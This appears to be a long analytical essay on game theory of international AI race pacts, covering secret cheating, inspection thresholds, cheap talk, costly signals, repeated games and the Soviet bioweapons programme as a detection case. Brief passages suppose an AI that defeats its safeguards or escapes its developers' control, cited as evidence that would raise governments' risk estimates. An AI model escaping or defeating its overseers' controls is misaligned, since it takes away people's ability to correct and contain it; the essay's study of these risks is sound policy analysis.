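When p is above 45%, A may wonder why B would cheat at all. B might think p is lower, care more about winning, or suspect A of cheating. So s is mostly a guess about what B's government believes, and A can't determine it by studying the technology.

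### How good detection has to be

Let the detection probability d be the chance that the other side discovers the secret race early enough to respond, and assume that both sides then race on equal terms. The cheat's expected payoff is 9 − 20p if it isn't discovered in time and −1 − 10p if it is, so secret racing is worthwhile only if d is below (9 − 20p)/(10(1 − p)).

| What the cheat believes p to be | Secret racing pays if d is below |
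|---|---|
| 5% | 84% |
| 10% | 78% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| 30% | 43% |
| 40% | 17% |

The more dangerous a government thinks AI is, the lower the chance of detection needed to deter it from cheating. Under Grace's payoffs, which treat catastrophe as no worse than defeat, a government that shares the median researcher's 5–10% estimate of the risk of catastrophe is hard to deter. If catastrophe is instead nine times as bad as victory is good, a 42% chance of detection deters a government that puts the risk at 5%, and a government that puts it above 9% has no reason to cheat even if it would never be caught.

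These thresholds depend heavily on what happens after detection. If the sincere side forgives the cheat and both return to restraint, the cheat loses only the one unit it spent on racing. With p at 30%, inspectors would then need to catch it 75% of the time instead of 43%. A country that wants its pact to last has a motive to forgive, and a cheat may count on that.

A head start also weakens the threat. If the cheat has a 75% chance of winning the race that follows its exposure, the threshold at a p of 30% rises to 86%. Above a 79% chance of winning, the cheat would rather race than keep the pact, even if it were certain to be caught. Inspections don't deter cheating if they find the secret data centre only after the cheat has trained the decisive model there.

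The chance of detection also reassures the sincere side, which might be able to respond before losing. With d at 50%, the suspicion A can tolerate at a p of 50% rises from 20% to about 64%. At a p of 30%, where a player who could cheat unseen would tolerate no suspicion, the limit becomes 14%. Inspections can therefore support a pact that would otherwise be a prisoner's dilemma, provided the players already trust each other somewhat.

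### Dangerous secrets and useful publications

So far p has been the same for secret work as for open work, but secrecy could well raise it. A hidden project can't ask outside experts to test its AI, it has fewer people who might notice a mistake, and any researcher who objects too loudly risks exposing it. If secrecy raises p from 30% to 50%, the lone racer's payoff falls from 3 to −1 and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

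The extra danger of racing in secret deters only a cheat who recognises it, and a leader who thinks his own scientists can control a superintelligence is unlikely to worry much about the lack of peer review. If he races in secret, everyone else is worse off than if he had raced openly. For example, a pact without inspections that persuades one country to stop and leads the other to race in secret might raise the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 50%.

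The sincere side may also make cheating easier by publishing safety research, which a rival can use without revealing its secret project. If this research lowers the project's risk from 50% to 40%, the lone racer's payoff rises from −1 to 1, which gives a player a reason to cheat where it previously had none.

Safety research can still be worth publishing even if it makes cheating more likely. In Grace's matrix, the side that restrains itself loses ten units whether the rival's AI works or escapes, so it gains nothing if the rival cheats carefully. But suppose it would lose 10 units by defeat and 100 by catastrophe. If publishing lowers the chance of catastrophe in a secret race from 50% to 40%, the expected loss from that race falls from 55 to 46. Publishing then does more good than harm unless it makes cheating at least a fifth more likely, for example by raising its chance from 10% to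 12%.

A country could announce that it has verified its safety methods but give the details only to rivals that admit inspectors. This would resemble a journal that Grace suggests as a way to slow AI research, which would verify a result and announce that it exists but withhold the details. She compares the journal with the way Leo Szilard and other physicists kept nuclear research from Germany in the 1940s. But a cheating rival that could not get the details of the safety methods might go ahead without them.

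The two sides may also disagree about p. If A puts it at 60%, A sees no sane reason for anyone to race in secret and may care little about inspections. If B puts it at 10%, B expects a payoff of 7 from cheating and will be deterred only if the probability of detection is at least 78%. A pact therefore needs inspections good enough to deter the signatory with the lowest estimate of p.

### How a small fear spreads

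Players who want a pact may still fail to keep one. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that a small chance that the other side is committed to racing can start an arms race between two governments that would almost certainly both have preferred peace.

In this model, two governments decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. If neither builds, both get 0. A government that builds incurs a financial, political or moral loss, and only that government knows its size. It gains a little if the other doesn't build. The worst outcome for either government is to be the only one that doesn't build.

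For example, suppose a government's cost of building is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8, the gain from building alone is 0.4, and the loss from being the only one unarmed is 10. A government whose cost is below 0.4 builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Only 5% of governments have costs this low, and the rest would hold back if they were sure their rival would.

But they are not sure. A government that sees a 5% chance of facing a committed racer will build if its own cost is below 0.88, because it prefers that cost to the risk of losing 10. This raises the share that builds to 11%. Facing an 11% chance of an armed rival, governments with costs up to about 1.5 also build, and the share reaches 18%. The share keeps rising, to 27%, 37%, 50%, 65% and 82%, until every government builds. This can happen without any government making a mistake, because each only has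 to work out what the others will do.

The spread reaches every government under what Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. For any cost of arming, the share of governments with that cost or lower, multiplied by the loss from being the only one unarmed, must be at least the cost itself. The condition fails if governments with fairly low costs are rare. In the example, if the other 95% all had costs above 0.88, none of them would follow the committed 5%.

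In an AI race, a player's private estimate of p can take the place of the cost. Suppose that Grace's payoffs apply, there are no inspections, and each side's estimate is equally likely to be anywhere from 44% to 70%, with each sticking to its own. Only the 4% of players with estimates below 45% would cheat on a rival they trusted. But a player at 45.5% tolerates very little suspicion, so that 4% chance is enough to make it cheat too. This raises the chance of cheating enough that a player at 46% also cheats, and the process continues until everybody races, including players who think catastrophe has a 70% chance.

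If the estimates instead run from 40% to 90%, more players (10%) are committed to racing, but the spread of racing can stop at 20% of players. Many more players in this range are too worried for a moderate suspicion to change their minds. Even then, the pact isn't safe, because a mutual race is still an equilibrium if everyone expects one. Still, a shared belief that AI is rather dangerous may be a poor foundation for a pact that can be broken in secret, even when nearly everyone's estimate is above the 45% threshold.

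Baliga and Sjöström treat the governments' costs as independent, since one can infer little about a leader's priorities from the price another country pays for weapons. But in the AI race, two governments' estimates of p depend partly on the same evidence. An AI that visibly escaped its developers' control would raise both estimates, and each government would know that the other had seen the escape.

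The spiral starts only if the two governments mistrust each other. If everyone knows what one government wants, and that government is not close to building, the other has no reason to arm out of fear. A government might therefore prevent a race by making its own beliefs about AI transparent, even if it learns nothing about its rival.

### What talk can and cannot do

The two sides could try to avoid a race by telling each other that they are holding back. Economists call such statements cheap talk, because a side gives up nothing by making them and is not bound by them. An AI lab's published safety standard is cheap talk if no one can check whether the lab follows it.

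Every government in the model, including one about to arm, wants its rival to stay unarmed. If peaceful statements persuaded rivals not to arm, every government would make them, and nobody could use them to tell peaceful governments from aggressive ones. Aggressive governments would not keep admitting that they are aggressive, because they would do better by lying. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race is certain if each government sounds aggressive when its cost of arming is below some level and peaceful when it is above that level.

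They find a stranger arrangement that does work. Normal governments, which have the highest costs of arming, truthfully say they are peaceful. Governments with the lowest costs also say they are peaceful but arm anyway, and those in the middle say they are aggressive. If two governments both say they are aggressive, both hold back. If only one does, both arm. If both say they are peaceful, normal governments hold back and those with the lowest costs arm.

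The liars sound peaceful because they want an unarmed rival and this is the best way to get one. Normal governments also sound peaceful, because sounding aggressive would lead them into more arms races. The middle group fears being caught unarmed but would also prefer not to waste money on weapons, so it values certainty most. It sounds aggressive because that lets it know exactly what its rival will do.

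The middle group's frankness stops the spiral. When a normal government hears peaceful words, it knows it isn't facing a government from the middle group. This removes some of the fear that would have spread from the liars through the middle group to everyone else. The normal government may still be facing a liar, but if liars are rare enough, the risk is worth taking.

Baliga and Sjöström conclude that talk can reduce the chance of an arms race from 100% to nearly zero when committed racers are rare enough. But in the earlier example, where 5% of governments are committed racers, their equations imply that both sides hold back only about 44% of the time after talking. If the gain from building alone is so small that only 0.7% are committed, both can hold back 69% of the time, but in another 21% of cases one side arms against a rival that trusted it. For both sides to hold back 98% of the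 time, only about one government in 100,000 could be a committed racer.

Part of this applies to secret racing in AI. The liars, whom Baliga and Sjöström call "insincere doves", are secret racers, and talk never exposes them. In any equilibrium where talk sometimes prevents a race, a committed racer sometimes arms against a peaceful opponent. Talk prevents races by calming players who would race only out of fear, so it can lower s but cannot reduce it to zero.

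The 1935 naval agreement between Britain and Germany is an example of what can go wrong. It limited the German fleet to 35% of the size of the British one. The British worried that they couldn't easily judge Hitler's real strength, but thought trusting him was worth the risk. Hitler had no intention of respecting the treaties he signed. In 1940 his propaganda minister, Joseph Goebbels, explained that Germany had hidden its real goals from its enemies until it was better armed than they were.

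Sincerity had not helped Britain in 1912 either, when Winston Churchill proposed a "naval holiday" for the following year and Germany took a hard line. But Baliga and Sjöström also mention the 1963 test ban treaty, which both superpowers may have signed sincerely, and Ronald Reagan, who called the Soviet Union an evil empire and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. These few cases were chosen to illustrate a theory, so they can't show how often each strategy works.

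Talk of this kind is useless in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side will arm even if it believes the other's assurances. Grace's game is a prisoner's dilemma when both players put p below 45% and neither can see what the other is doing. Baliga and Sjöström warn that a large advantage from striking first makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely, and the decisive lead that Aschenbrenner expects from superintelligence would be such an advantage. On his own assumptions, he would be right to put little faith in reassurances.

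The part about sounding aggressive seems much harder to apply. Two governments that had just announced an all-out AI race would have to conclude from this that both would hold back. In practice, each would probably start building. Baliga and Sjöström also admit that nations are not single actors with one set of preferences, and the same is true of AI labs. They suggest that extremists in one country might riot to frighten the other country's leader into arming. A company that wanted its government to race could similarly exaggerate what foreign labs were doing.

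Talk about AI, however, can change a government's estimate of p by providing evidence, whereas the governments' costs in their weapons model are fixed. If A shows B an experiment in which an AI defeats its safeguards, and B can repeat it, B may raise its estimate from 30% to 60% and lose its reason to cheat, even if it doesn't trust A. Grace argues that any rational government should worry about losing power to machines whose goals it can't verify.

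### Signals that cost a cheat more

When talk is not enough, a sincere player can try to prove itself by doing something expensive, but the expense alone proves nothing. Suppose a cheat puts p at 30%, a sincere player puts it at 60%, and each faces a rival that will race unless it is convinced. If the cheat convinces its rival, it races alone for 3 instead of racing openly for −4, a gain of 7. If the sincere player convinces its rival, it gets 0 from mutual restraint instead of −7 from a mutual race, also a gain of 7. The cheat would therefore pay any fee that the sincere player would pay for a certificate of good intentions.

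A costly signal has to be harder on a cheat than on a sincere player. The standard account is a model by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, which *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) describes and tests. Two players meet twice, and each time both choose whether to cooperate or compete. The second meeting usually matters more. Each player is either benign, with the preferences of a stag hunt, or hostile, with those of a prisoner's dilemma, and knows only its own type.

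In the second meeting, a benign player gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting the other, while a hostile player gets the reverse. Either type loses 1 if the other exploits it and gets 0 if both compete. The payoffs in the first meeting are these numbers multiplied by the size of its stakes. Without a signal, a benign player should cooperate only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to be benign.

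The first meeting can reveal whether a player is benign or hostile if the stakes are neither too low nor too high. If they are very low, a hostile player will cooperate, giving up a small prize for the chance of a larger one later. If they are very high, even a benign player won't risk cooperating. In between, benign players cooperate and hostile ones don't, so each side learns the other's type before the important choice.

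Offensive realists, who think states must always assume the worst about each other, object that such a middle range may not exist, because a signal risky enough to deter a hostile state will also deter a frightened benign one. Kydd answers that both types lose equally when a rival exploits them, but only a hostile state also gives up something it wants by not exploiting the rival. The hostile state therefore always gives up more by cooperating, so however little the states trust each other, there will be some stakes that a benign state would accept and a hostile one would not.

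With these payoffs, if t is the chance that the other player is benign, and t is below one half, the stakes of the first meeting must be between 2t and 2t/(1 − 2t) times those of the second. When t is one third, the range is 67% to 200%. At 10%, it is only 20% to 25%, and at 5% it is 10% to 11%. Kydd's range never quite disappears, but two deeply suspicious governments would have to judge the importance of their first deal very precisely.

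Yoder and Haynes tested the model on 321 people, almost all of them students at Purdue University, who played it for money across 18 sessions. They told each player the chance that the other was benign, which was one third, one half or two thirds, and varied the stakes of the first meeting from one fifth to twice those of the second. Benign players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest, so cooperation was a better sign of good intentions when it was riskier. Pairs of benign players were most likely to end up cooperating at intermediate stakes, as Kydd predicts.

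The students still cooperated far less than the model predicted. Yoder and Haynes had deliberately made cooperation easy, and under 14 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust, the model predicted that pairs of benign players would always cooperate in the second meeting. When the chance of a benign partner was one third, between 60% and 80% of benign pairs failed to cooperate even at intermediate stakes. Unlike heads of government, the students were playing for a few dollars a game at most, but they also knew the exact odds and payoffs, which no government would, and it is hard to see why real leaders would find it easier to trust each other.

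Kydd's example of success is Mikhail Gorbachev, who withdrew Soviet forces from Europe in the late 1980s, often without waiting for anything in return. The withdrawals convinced even very suspicious Western observers because an expansionist leader would not have given up so much. Publishing a safety standard is a much weaker signal. A secret racer can write one as easily as anyone else, and may write a stricter one, since it doesn't intend to follow it.

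*Decoding Intentions*, a 2023 brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, considers how governments and companies could send costly signals about AI. It defines a credible signal as a pledge whose maker would suffer political, reputational or financial harm for breaking it. A secret racer would suffer that harm, however great, only if somebody discovered the breach. In Grace's game with p at 30%, a 5-unit penalty on top of the resulting race would lower the detection probability needed for deterrence from 43% to 25%.

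Giving up the means to race makes secret racing less attractive even when nobody is watching. Suppose a country that secretly plans to race hands half of its AI chips to a neutral party, and this halves its chance of finishing the AI. Its payoff from racing alone drops from 3 to 1, and a 20% chance of detection is then enough to stop it. If its rival also holds back, a country that really means to hold back loses only what it could have earned from other uses of the chips. But if the rival cheats, that country has lost half of its ability to respond, which is the fear that offensive realists describe.

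Hardware built into AI chips might avoid this problem. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss adding to each chip a small processor that could let a country make verifiable claims about what the chip has done and will do. A country that accepted these processors on all its chips could still use the chips for ordinary work, and would give up very little unless it planned to break the rules. The processors wouldn't reveal undeclared chips, and Aarne and Petrie rely on retaliation to deter whatever violations inspectors can detect.

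An announcement can also become costly because other people act on it. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance*, an article in the British Journal of Political Science, argues that a leader can reveal peaceful intentions simply by stating them if competitive markets make expensive adjustments in the expectation of cooperation. If a government announced an AI moratorium and investors believed it, they would move their money out of data centres, making it harder for anyone who planned to keep racing to fund the work. This would hurt a government that could fund a secret project from its military budget less than a company that needs to raise billions of dollars.

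CSET warns that costly signals involve trade-offs between transparency, privacy and security, and that they can confuse some of their intended audience. A lab that lets foreign inspectors examine its models to prove its honesty may help the inspectors' government steal those models. A rival may also mistake a pause forced by a shortage of chips or money for a sincere one.

The size of the prize is a harder problem for costly signals in AI. Kydd's first meeting works because a hostile player doesn't want to pass up what it could take immediately. If control of a superintelligence is worth vastly more than anything the two sides could agree on beforehand, a secret racer will comply with every early deal. A first step worth 1% of the final prize would separate hostile players from benign ones only if each side thought there was about a 0.5% chance that the other was benign. At any higher level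 of trust, a secret racer would have reason, at least some of the time, to comply fully until the prize was within reach.

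## Repeated choices and the threat of retaliation

In most of the games so far, each player chooses once. Real governments and labs choose every year and can react to what the other side did the year before. A country that would cheat in a single round may therefore keep a pact if cheating would start a race that lasts for the rest of the game. How well that threat works depends on how much of the game is left, and AGI could end the game at any time.

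### A single round

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study both versions in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND. Two countries each choose either a baseline pace of development, which corresponds to restraint, or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk, which corresponds to racing. One of the two countries always builds AGI, even if both choose restraint.

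The country that builds AGI first gets A and the other gets B. If both race or both hold back, each has an even chance of being first. If only one races, the other is first with probability x, which is below one half. If either country races, both lose c, which represents the expected harm from loss of control, misuse and war. For example, a c of 1 could represent a 10% chance of losing 10.

If only one country races, its chance of being first rises from one half to 1 − x. This raises its expected utility by (0.5 − x)(A − B), but racing also reduces it by c. Racing is dominant if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c.

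Abraham and colleagues use only letters, so suppose that A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.3. The extra chance of being first is then worth 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, and one country's payoffs are:

| | Both restrain | Lone racer | Both race | Lone restrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 | 6.6 | 5 | 3.4 |
| c = 2 | 6 | 5.6 | 4 | 2.4 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the cost c is 1 and a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game, when c is 2. If a country's rival is already racing, joining in always adds 1.6 to the country's payoff, because it loses c either way. Neither country would stay out of a race the other had started, however high c is, so this model does not allow for a suicide race.

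### Many rounds

In the repeated version, the countries choose again each round until one of them builds AGI. Let h be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. (Abraham and colleagues call this p, but the other models use p for the probability of catastrophe.) If AGI arrives, the countries get the payoffs above. If it doesn't, each earns an interim return that round from the AI it already has.

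Suppose c is 1 and a country's interim return is 1 when both restrain, 0.8 when both race, 1.5 when it races alone and 0.5 when it restrains alone. If neither country ever changes its action, each country's expected total is its payoff from the first table plus h/(1 − h) times its interim return. Here h/(1 − h) is the average number of rounds that pass without AGI, which is 9 when h is 90% and 0.25 when h is 20%.

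| | Both restrain | Lone racer | Both race | Lone restrainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h = 90% | 15 | 20.1 | 12.2 | 7.9 |
| h = 20% | 6.25 | 6.98 | 5.2 | 3.53 |

Without retaliation, a country would break the pact in either row. Suppose instead that both countries restrain until one races, and then both race until AGI arrives, a strategy game theorists call a grim trigger. At an h of 90%, a country that breaks the pact has a 10% chance of getting AGI in that round, worth 6.6. Otherwise it gets 1.5 for the round and then a mutual race worth 12.2. Its expected payoff is 0.1 × 6.6 + 0.9 × 13.7, or about 13. Keeping the pact is worth 15, so the threat of retaliation is enough to deter a country from breaking it.

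The other side would also carry out the threat, because racing against a racer gives it 12.2 and restraint only 7.9. But it would do even better by forgiving the cheat and restoring the pact, if it could trust the cheat to comply. Temporary retaliation can also work. With these numbers, three rounds of racing before both sides return to restraint are enough to deter a breach, while one or two are slightly too few.

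Whether retaliation can sustain a pact depends heavily on the interim returns. Abraham and colleagues show that if AGI is distant enough, it can do so whenever mutual restraint earns more per round than a mutual race. They treat this as a condition and don't try to show that it is true, and it could easily be false for one of the players. If a mutual race gave a country 1.1 per round instead of 0.8, perhaps because racing produced products it could sell, a breach would be worth about 15.4 to it, and the threat would fail because the country would not dislike the race that followed.

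### When AGI is close

When h is 20%, keeping the pact is worth 6.25. A country that breaks it expects 0.8 × 6.6 + 0.2 × (1.5 + 5.2), or about 6.6, so it races. With these payoffs, the pact holds only if h is above about 47%.

As AGI gets closer, the gain to a country from racing alone for one round changes little, from 0.51 when h is 90% to 0.58 when h is 20%. The expected punishment falls much more, from 2.52 to 0.21, because the rival can retaliate only if the game continues. The threat of retaliation therefore does little to deter a country that expects to have AGI soon.

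The pact may also fail long before AGI is close. Abraham and colleagues recall a standard result about a prisoner's dilemma that lasts for a known number of rounds. In the last round, there is no future cooperation to protect, so both players race. Both know this in the round before, so they have nothing to lose by racing then either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The AGI race avoids this result only because nobody knows when AGI will arrive.

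Abraham and colleagues keep h constant, which they list as a limit of their model. Suppose instead that a round is a year, that h is 90% now, and that both countries know it will drop to 20% in exactly five years. They know they will race then, so by the same backward reasoning they race now. If they are unsure of the date, the pact can hold. With the same payoffs, it holds as long as the chance of h dropping in any one year is below about 28%. A confident public forecast of when AGI will arrive could therefore weaken a pact more than a vague one would.

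All of this applies to a prisoner's dilemma. If c is 2, the same permanent retaliation deters a breach at every value of h. Retaliation helps such a pact most when AGI is distant, because at an h of 90% a country racing alone would earn 1.5 a round for a long time and expect 19.1 if nobody responded. Once h falls below about 44%, the danger of building AGI recklessly outweighs those earnings, and each country holds back without any threat, provided it trusts the other to do the same. As AGI approaches, a pact therefore weakens if the countries think the danger is moderate, but strengthens if they think it is severe.

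### A breach that nobody sees

Abraham and colleagues note that punishment can work only if countries can detect a breach, but they assume in their equations that each country always sees what the other did. The figures that follow are calculated from their payoffs and are not RAND's results. At an h of 90%, restraint is worth 15, while a breach is worth about 13 if the other side sees and punishes it and about 20 if the other side never discovers it.

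If inspectors had only one chance to discover the breach, in its first round, they would need to succeed about 72% of the time. The one-off game with secret racing had a single detection probability of this kind. In a repeated game, however, inspectors can look again every round, and the cheat has to stay hidden until AGI arrives. If inspectors have the same chance of finding the secret project in each round, the chance they need is the gain from a round of racing alone divided by the expected punishment:

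| h | Gain from one round of racing alone | Expected loss if punished | Detection needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.51 | 4.56 | 11% |
| 90% | 0.51 | 2.52 | 20% |
| 80% | 0.52 | 1.44 | 36% |
| 60% | 0.54 | 0.78 | 69% |
| 20% | 0.58 | 0.21 | Certain detection is not enough |

Mediocre inspections can protect a pact made early, and the same inspections become useless later unless they improve quickly.

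As in the one-off game, a head start weakens the threat of retaliation. If the cheat keeps a 70% chance of being first in the race after it is caught, that race is worth 13.8 to it instead of 12.2. At an h of 90%, the chance of detection needed each round to deter cheating then rises from 20% to 47%.

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, examines how much time the other side has to respond to a breach. The model covers one decision during an agreed pause between a leader and a follower. Each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, and 1.0 if both race. A country that waits while the other advances gets 0.6, so it will restart its own programme if it discovers the breach in time. The expected value of cheating is therefore 3.2 minus 2.2 times the chance of timely detection, and a chance of about 32% is enough to deter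 cheating.

In Gan's main scenario, the follower is six months behind. It needs 12 months to catch a leader that has paused, because most of its progress comes from copying the leader and there is less to copy as it gets closer. This catch-up time shrinks during the pause because both countries keep adding chips, doubling total computing power every six months. A secret programme started after a year of honest compliance could catch the leader in 8.6 months, and one started after two years could do it in 5.7. In the two-year case, inspectors have less than half the original time to find the programme, so they have to look more than twice as hard.

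A country will pay no more for inspections than it gains from the pact. In Gan's example, inspections become too expensive after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pact to 31.8 months, and doubling it prevents any agreement. If both countries also commit to verified safety research, which makes cooperation more valuable, the pact lasts 25.5 months. By the same logic, a treaty that stopped the two countries from adding chips would keep the window from shrinking.

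Gan says that no evidence guides the values behind the payoffs, so the dates only illustrate the mechanism. The model also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. Yet if the follower in this scenario cheated from the first day and the leader waited out a full 36-month pause, the leader would still reach the final level of AI first, soon after restarting. The shrinking window matters only if a temporary lead is itself useful, for instance by making an attack possible. And with a 32% chance of detection, a government that cheats anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

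### Sabotage, first strikes and growing risk

Abraham and colleagues allow only one kind of retaliation, a return to racing, which the cheat can't prevent. Root starts with a single round of mutual sabotage and then adds more violent possibilities: "wonder weapons" that AGI breakthroughs might produce, repeated rounds, and preemptive strikes. He finds that each addition makes the competition worse.

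His result for repeated rounds is the opposite of the hopeful one in the earlier RAND model. The two results are compatible because repetition helps only when players can threaten each other with something they fear and can't escape. In the earlier example, a country that could disable its rival's data centres before racing would face no retaliation. Its breach would be worth 20 instead of 13, the same as an undiscovered breach. The threat of future punishment then gives a country that plans to cheat a reason to strike first.

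In Root's model, accumulating risk could make cooperation possible. The model of Abraham and colleagues has no such risk, because countries incur c only if one of them is racing in the round when AGI arrives. They could race for ten rounds and avoid c by slowing down for the last one. Suppose instead that every earlier round of racing adds 0.6 to c. At an h of 90%, a secret race lasts an average of nine rounds before the round when AGI arrives, so its expected payoff falls by 5.4, from 20.1 to 14.7. That is less than the 15 from restraint, so a country that understood the danger would not cheat even if it were sure to escape discovery. At an h of 20%, the same change lowers the expected payoff by only 0.15, and the country still cheats.

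### Equal players and a fixed cost

The two countries in the RAND model are equally capable, place the same value on every outcome and hold the same beliefs. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that none of this need be true. Suppose the countries differ only in their beliefs about timing, and one puts h at 90% while the other puts it at 20%. The first sees a long future worth protecting, but the second expects AGI almost at once and breaks the pact. Two governments can therefore agree about how dangerous AI is and still fail to restrain each other, because one expects AGI sooner.

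They also assume that c is the same whether one country races or both do. In the single round, if c is 1 with one country racing, joining the race is worthwhile for the second only if c stays below 2.6 when it joins. Above that, the contest becomes a game of chicken. Abraham and colleagues call the conditions for chicken in their model "generally unrealistic," but that judgment applies to a fixed c, and they grant that the game would change if c rose when the second country joined.

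As the cost of a mutual race rises, the threat of retaliation becomes a stronger deterrent but less credible. When h is 20%, a mutual race would have to cost at least 2.85 to deter a breach. But the injured country would join a race only if the cost were below about 2.7, so it would not carry out a punishment severe enough to deter. When h is 90%, the threat remains credible up to a cost of 5.3. If a second racer doubled c from 1 to 2, the value of a breach would fall from about 13 to about 12, making the pact safer.

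Racing also doesn't bring AGI any sooner in this model. It changes only who gets there first and how dangerous the result is. This is a strange feature in a model of a race, since many people want developers to slow down so that there is more time for safety research.

### Firms that can change speed at any time

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) treat time as the central issue. They wrote the paper in September, after Dario Amodei and other heads of AI companies had spoken in favor of "pacing the frontier," or slowing AI development until safety research catches up. They ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to.

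At every moment, each of two firms chooses a speed from zero, which is a pause, to one, which is racing. Safety research advances on its own at a speed g, between zero and one. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety research can handle. Above that level, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and the risk never falls as the gap between capability and safety widens. A firm's profits grow at rate α times its own speed and shrink at rate β times its rival's, where α is greater than β.

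Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of a race with the "effective hazard", the constant risk per unit of time that would leave the firms as badly off as the actual, changing risk does. They compare two patterns of behavior. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, a leader close enough to the safety level slows or stops until its rival catches up, and the two then advance together at the speed of safety research.

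| Effective hazard | Equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing |
| Between the two cutoffs | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Only pacing |

In one example, safety research moves half as fast as a racing firm. Dividing all the other rates in the example by ten turns them into plausible annual figures without changing the game. Each firm's own racing then raises its profits by 20% a year, its rival's racing lowers them by 10% a year, and both firms discount future profits at 30% a year.

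Both firms' profits grow by 10% a year if both race and by 5% if both pace. Racing is therefore better for both if the hazard is below 5% a year, which is the lower cutoff. The upper cutoff is 10%, because a leader that slows to the pace of safety while its rival keeps racing gives up half of its own 20% growth, which is worthwhile only if it avoids a hazard of more than 10%.

The example's effective hazard is 9%, between the two. Pacing is worth four years of current profits to each firm, and racing about 3.4. But a leader that is a year ahead and knows its rival will never slow down gets slightly more by racing, 3.45 years of profits against 3.40. This resembles a stag hunt, where each firm slows down if it expects the other to cooperate once it has caught up.

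A higher hazard favors pacing. Tan found that a larger loss from catastrophe does not slow a player who expects its rival to deploy anyway, but in this model the rival can see a slowdown and respond to it. Faster safety research also favors pacing. If it moved at 80% of racing speed instead of 50%, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, because the firms would give up less growth by slowing to match it. With a constant hazard of 4.5% a year, that change alone would move the firms from the range where racing is the only equilibrium to the range where pacing is the only equilibrium.

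The lower cutoff is bad for everyone outside the firms. In the original example, firms facing a constant hazard of 4% a year would race because they count only their own lost profits, even though the chance of disaster over ten years would be about a third. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that cared about the harm to society would find pacing easier to sustain.

The threat of a permanent race does not lower that cutoff either. Fudenberg and Koh prove that, as long as the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, firms that start level with safety can pace forever if and only if each gets at least as much from pacing as from a mutual race. In their model the rival reacts instantly, so a firm that cheats gets no head start and can expect only a mutual race, whereas a cheat in the RAND model races alone for a full round before anyone reacts.

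This depends on what the firms can see. In the main version, each firm knows the other's exact capabilities at every moment, including those of unreleased models. Both also know the state of safety research and how the risk depends on it. Real companies test new models internally before the public hears of them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider a version in which a firm sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, when the rival deploys its model. A firm can then build a lead in secret and keep it after its rival starts to race.

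When the hazard is below the lower cutoff, pacing is impossible, however short the delay. Between the cutoffs, pacing is possible only if the delay is short enough. With the annual figures above and a constant hazard, the paper's formula puts the longest workable delay at about ten and a half months when the hazard is 6%, and about six years when it is 9%. Above the upper cutoff, pacing is possible however long the delay, because a firm that thinks AI is this dangerous would not race ahead of a pacing rival even if it could hide its lead forever. But with any delay, a joint race is also an equilibrium, so firms that expect each other to race may still do so.

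Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could gain by revealing their internal progress before deployment, for example to an outside evaluator such as METR, which tests advanced AI models. Their other model, *Racing to Ruin*, gives a reason for caution. In it, a firm that stops can never restart, so it can't retaliate, and each firm fears that its rival may be a type that never stops. When trust is low, both race until disaster strikes, and when it is moderate, they may either race or stop at once. At moderate trust, somewhat faster detection can eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop at once, because each firm would rather wait a little to see whether the other stops first. Stopping at once becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

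## Detecting a secret race: Soviet biological weapons and proposals for AI

Every pact in the earlier models depends on the chance of catching a cheat, which so far has been an assumption. The Soviet biological weapons programme suggests how low that chance can be in practice. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans the development and production of such weapons, in April 1972, but kept developing them for about 20 years.

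### Seventeen years of cheating

The Soviet Union was already breaking the treaty when it signed. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes a decision between 1969 and 1971 to use genetic engineering, then brand new, to create more dangerous germs. A top-secret 1971 order set up Biopreparat, an organisation disguised as a civilian drug maker. At its peak the programme employed 25,000 to 32,000 people in 20 to 30 laboratories and institutes, according to the Federation of American Scientists' guide *Biological Weapons*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories. In *Biohazard*, his memoir of working for Biopreparat, Alibek recalls that nearly every important branch of the Soviet government took part.

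Western governments knew very little about the Soviet program. An assessment quoted in FAS's *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls American intelligence on it "meager and often of dubious value" in the 1970s and only slightly better in the 1980s. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. American officials suspected a weapons plant, but Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and nobody outside the country could prove them wrong.

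Much better evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain and described the network of laboratories. His information led George Bush, Margaret Thatcher and John Major to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Even so, the programme continued after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to it in 1992 and admitted that it had violated the treaty, though Russian officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to denying it.

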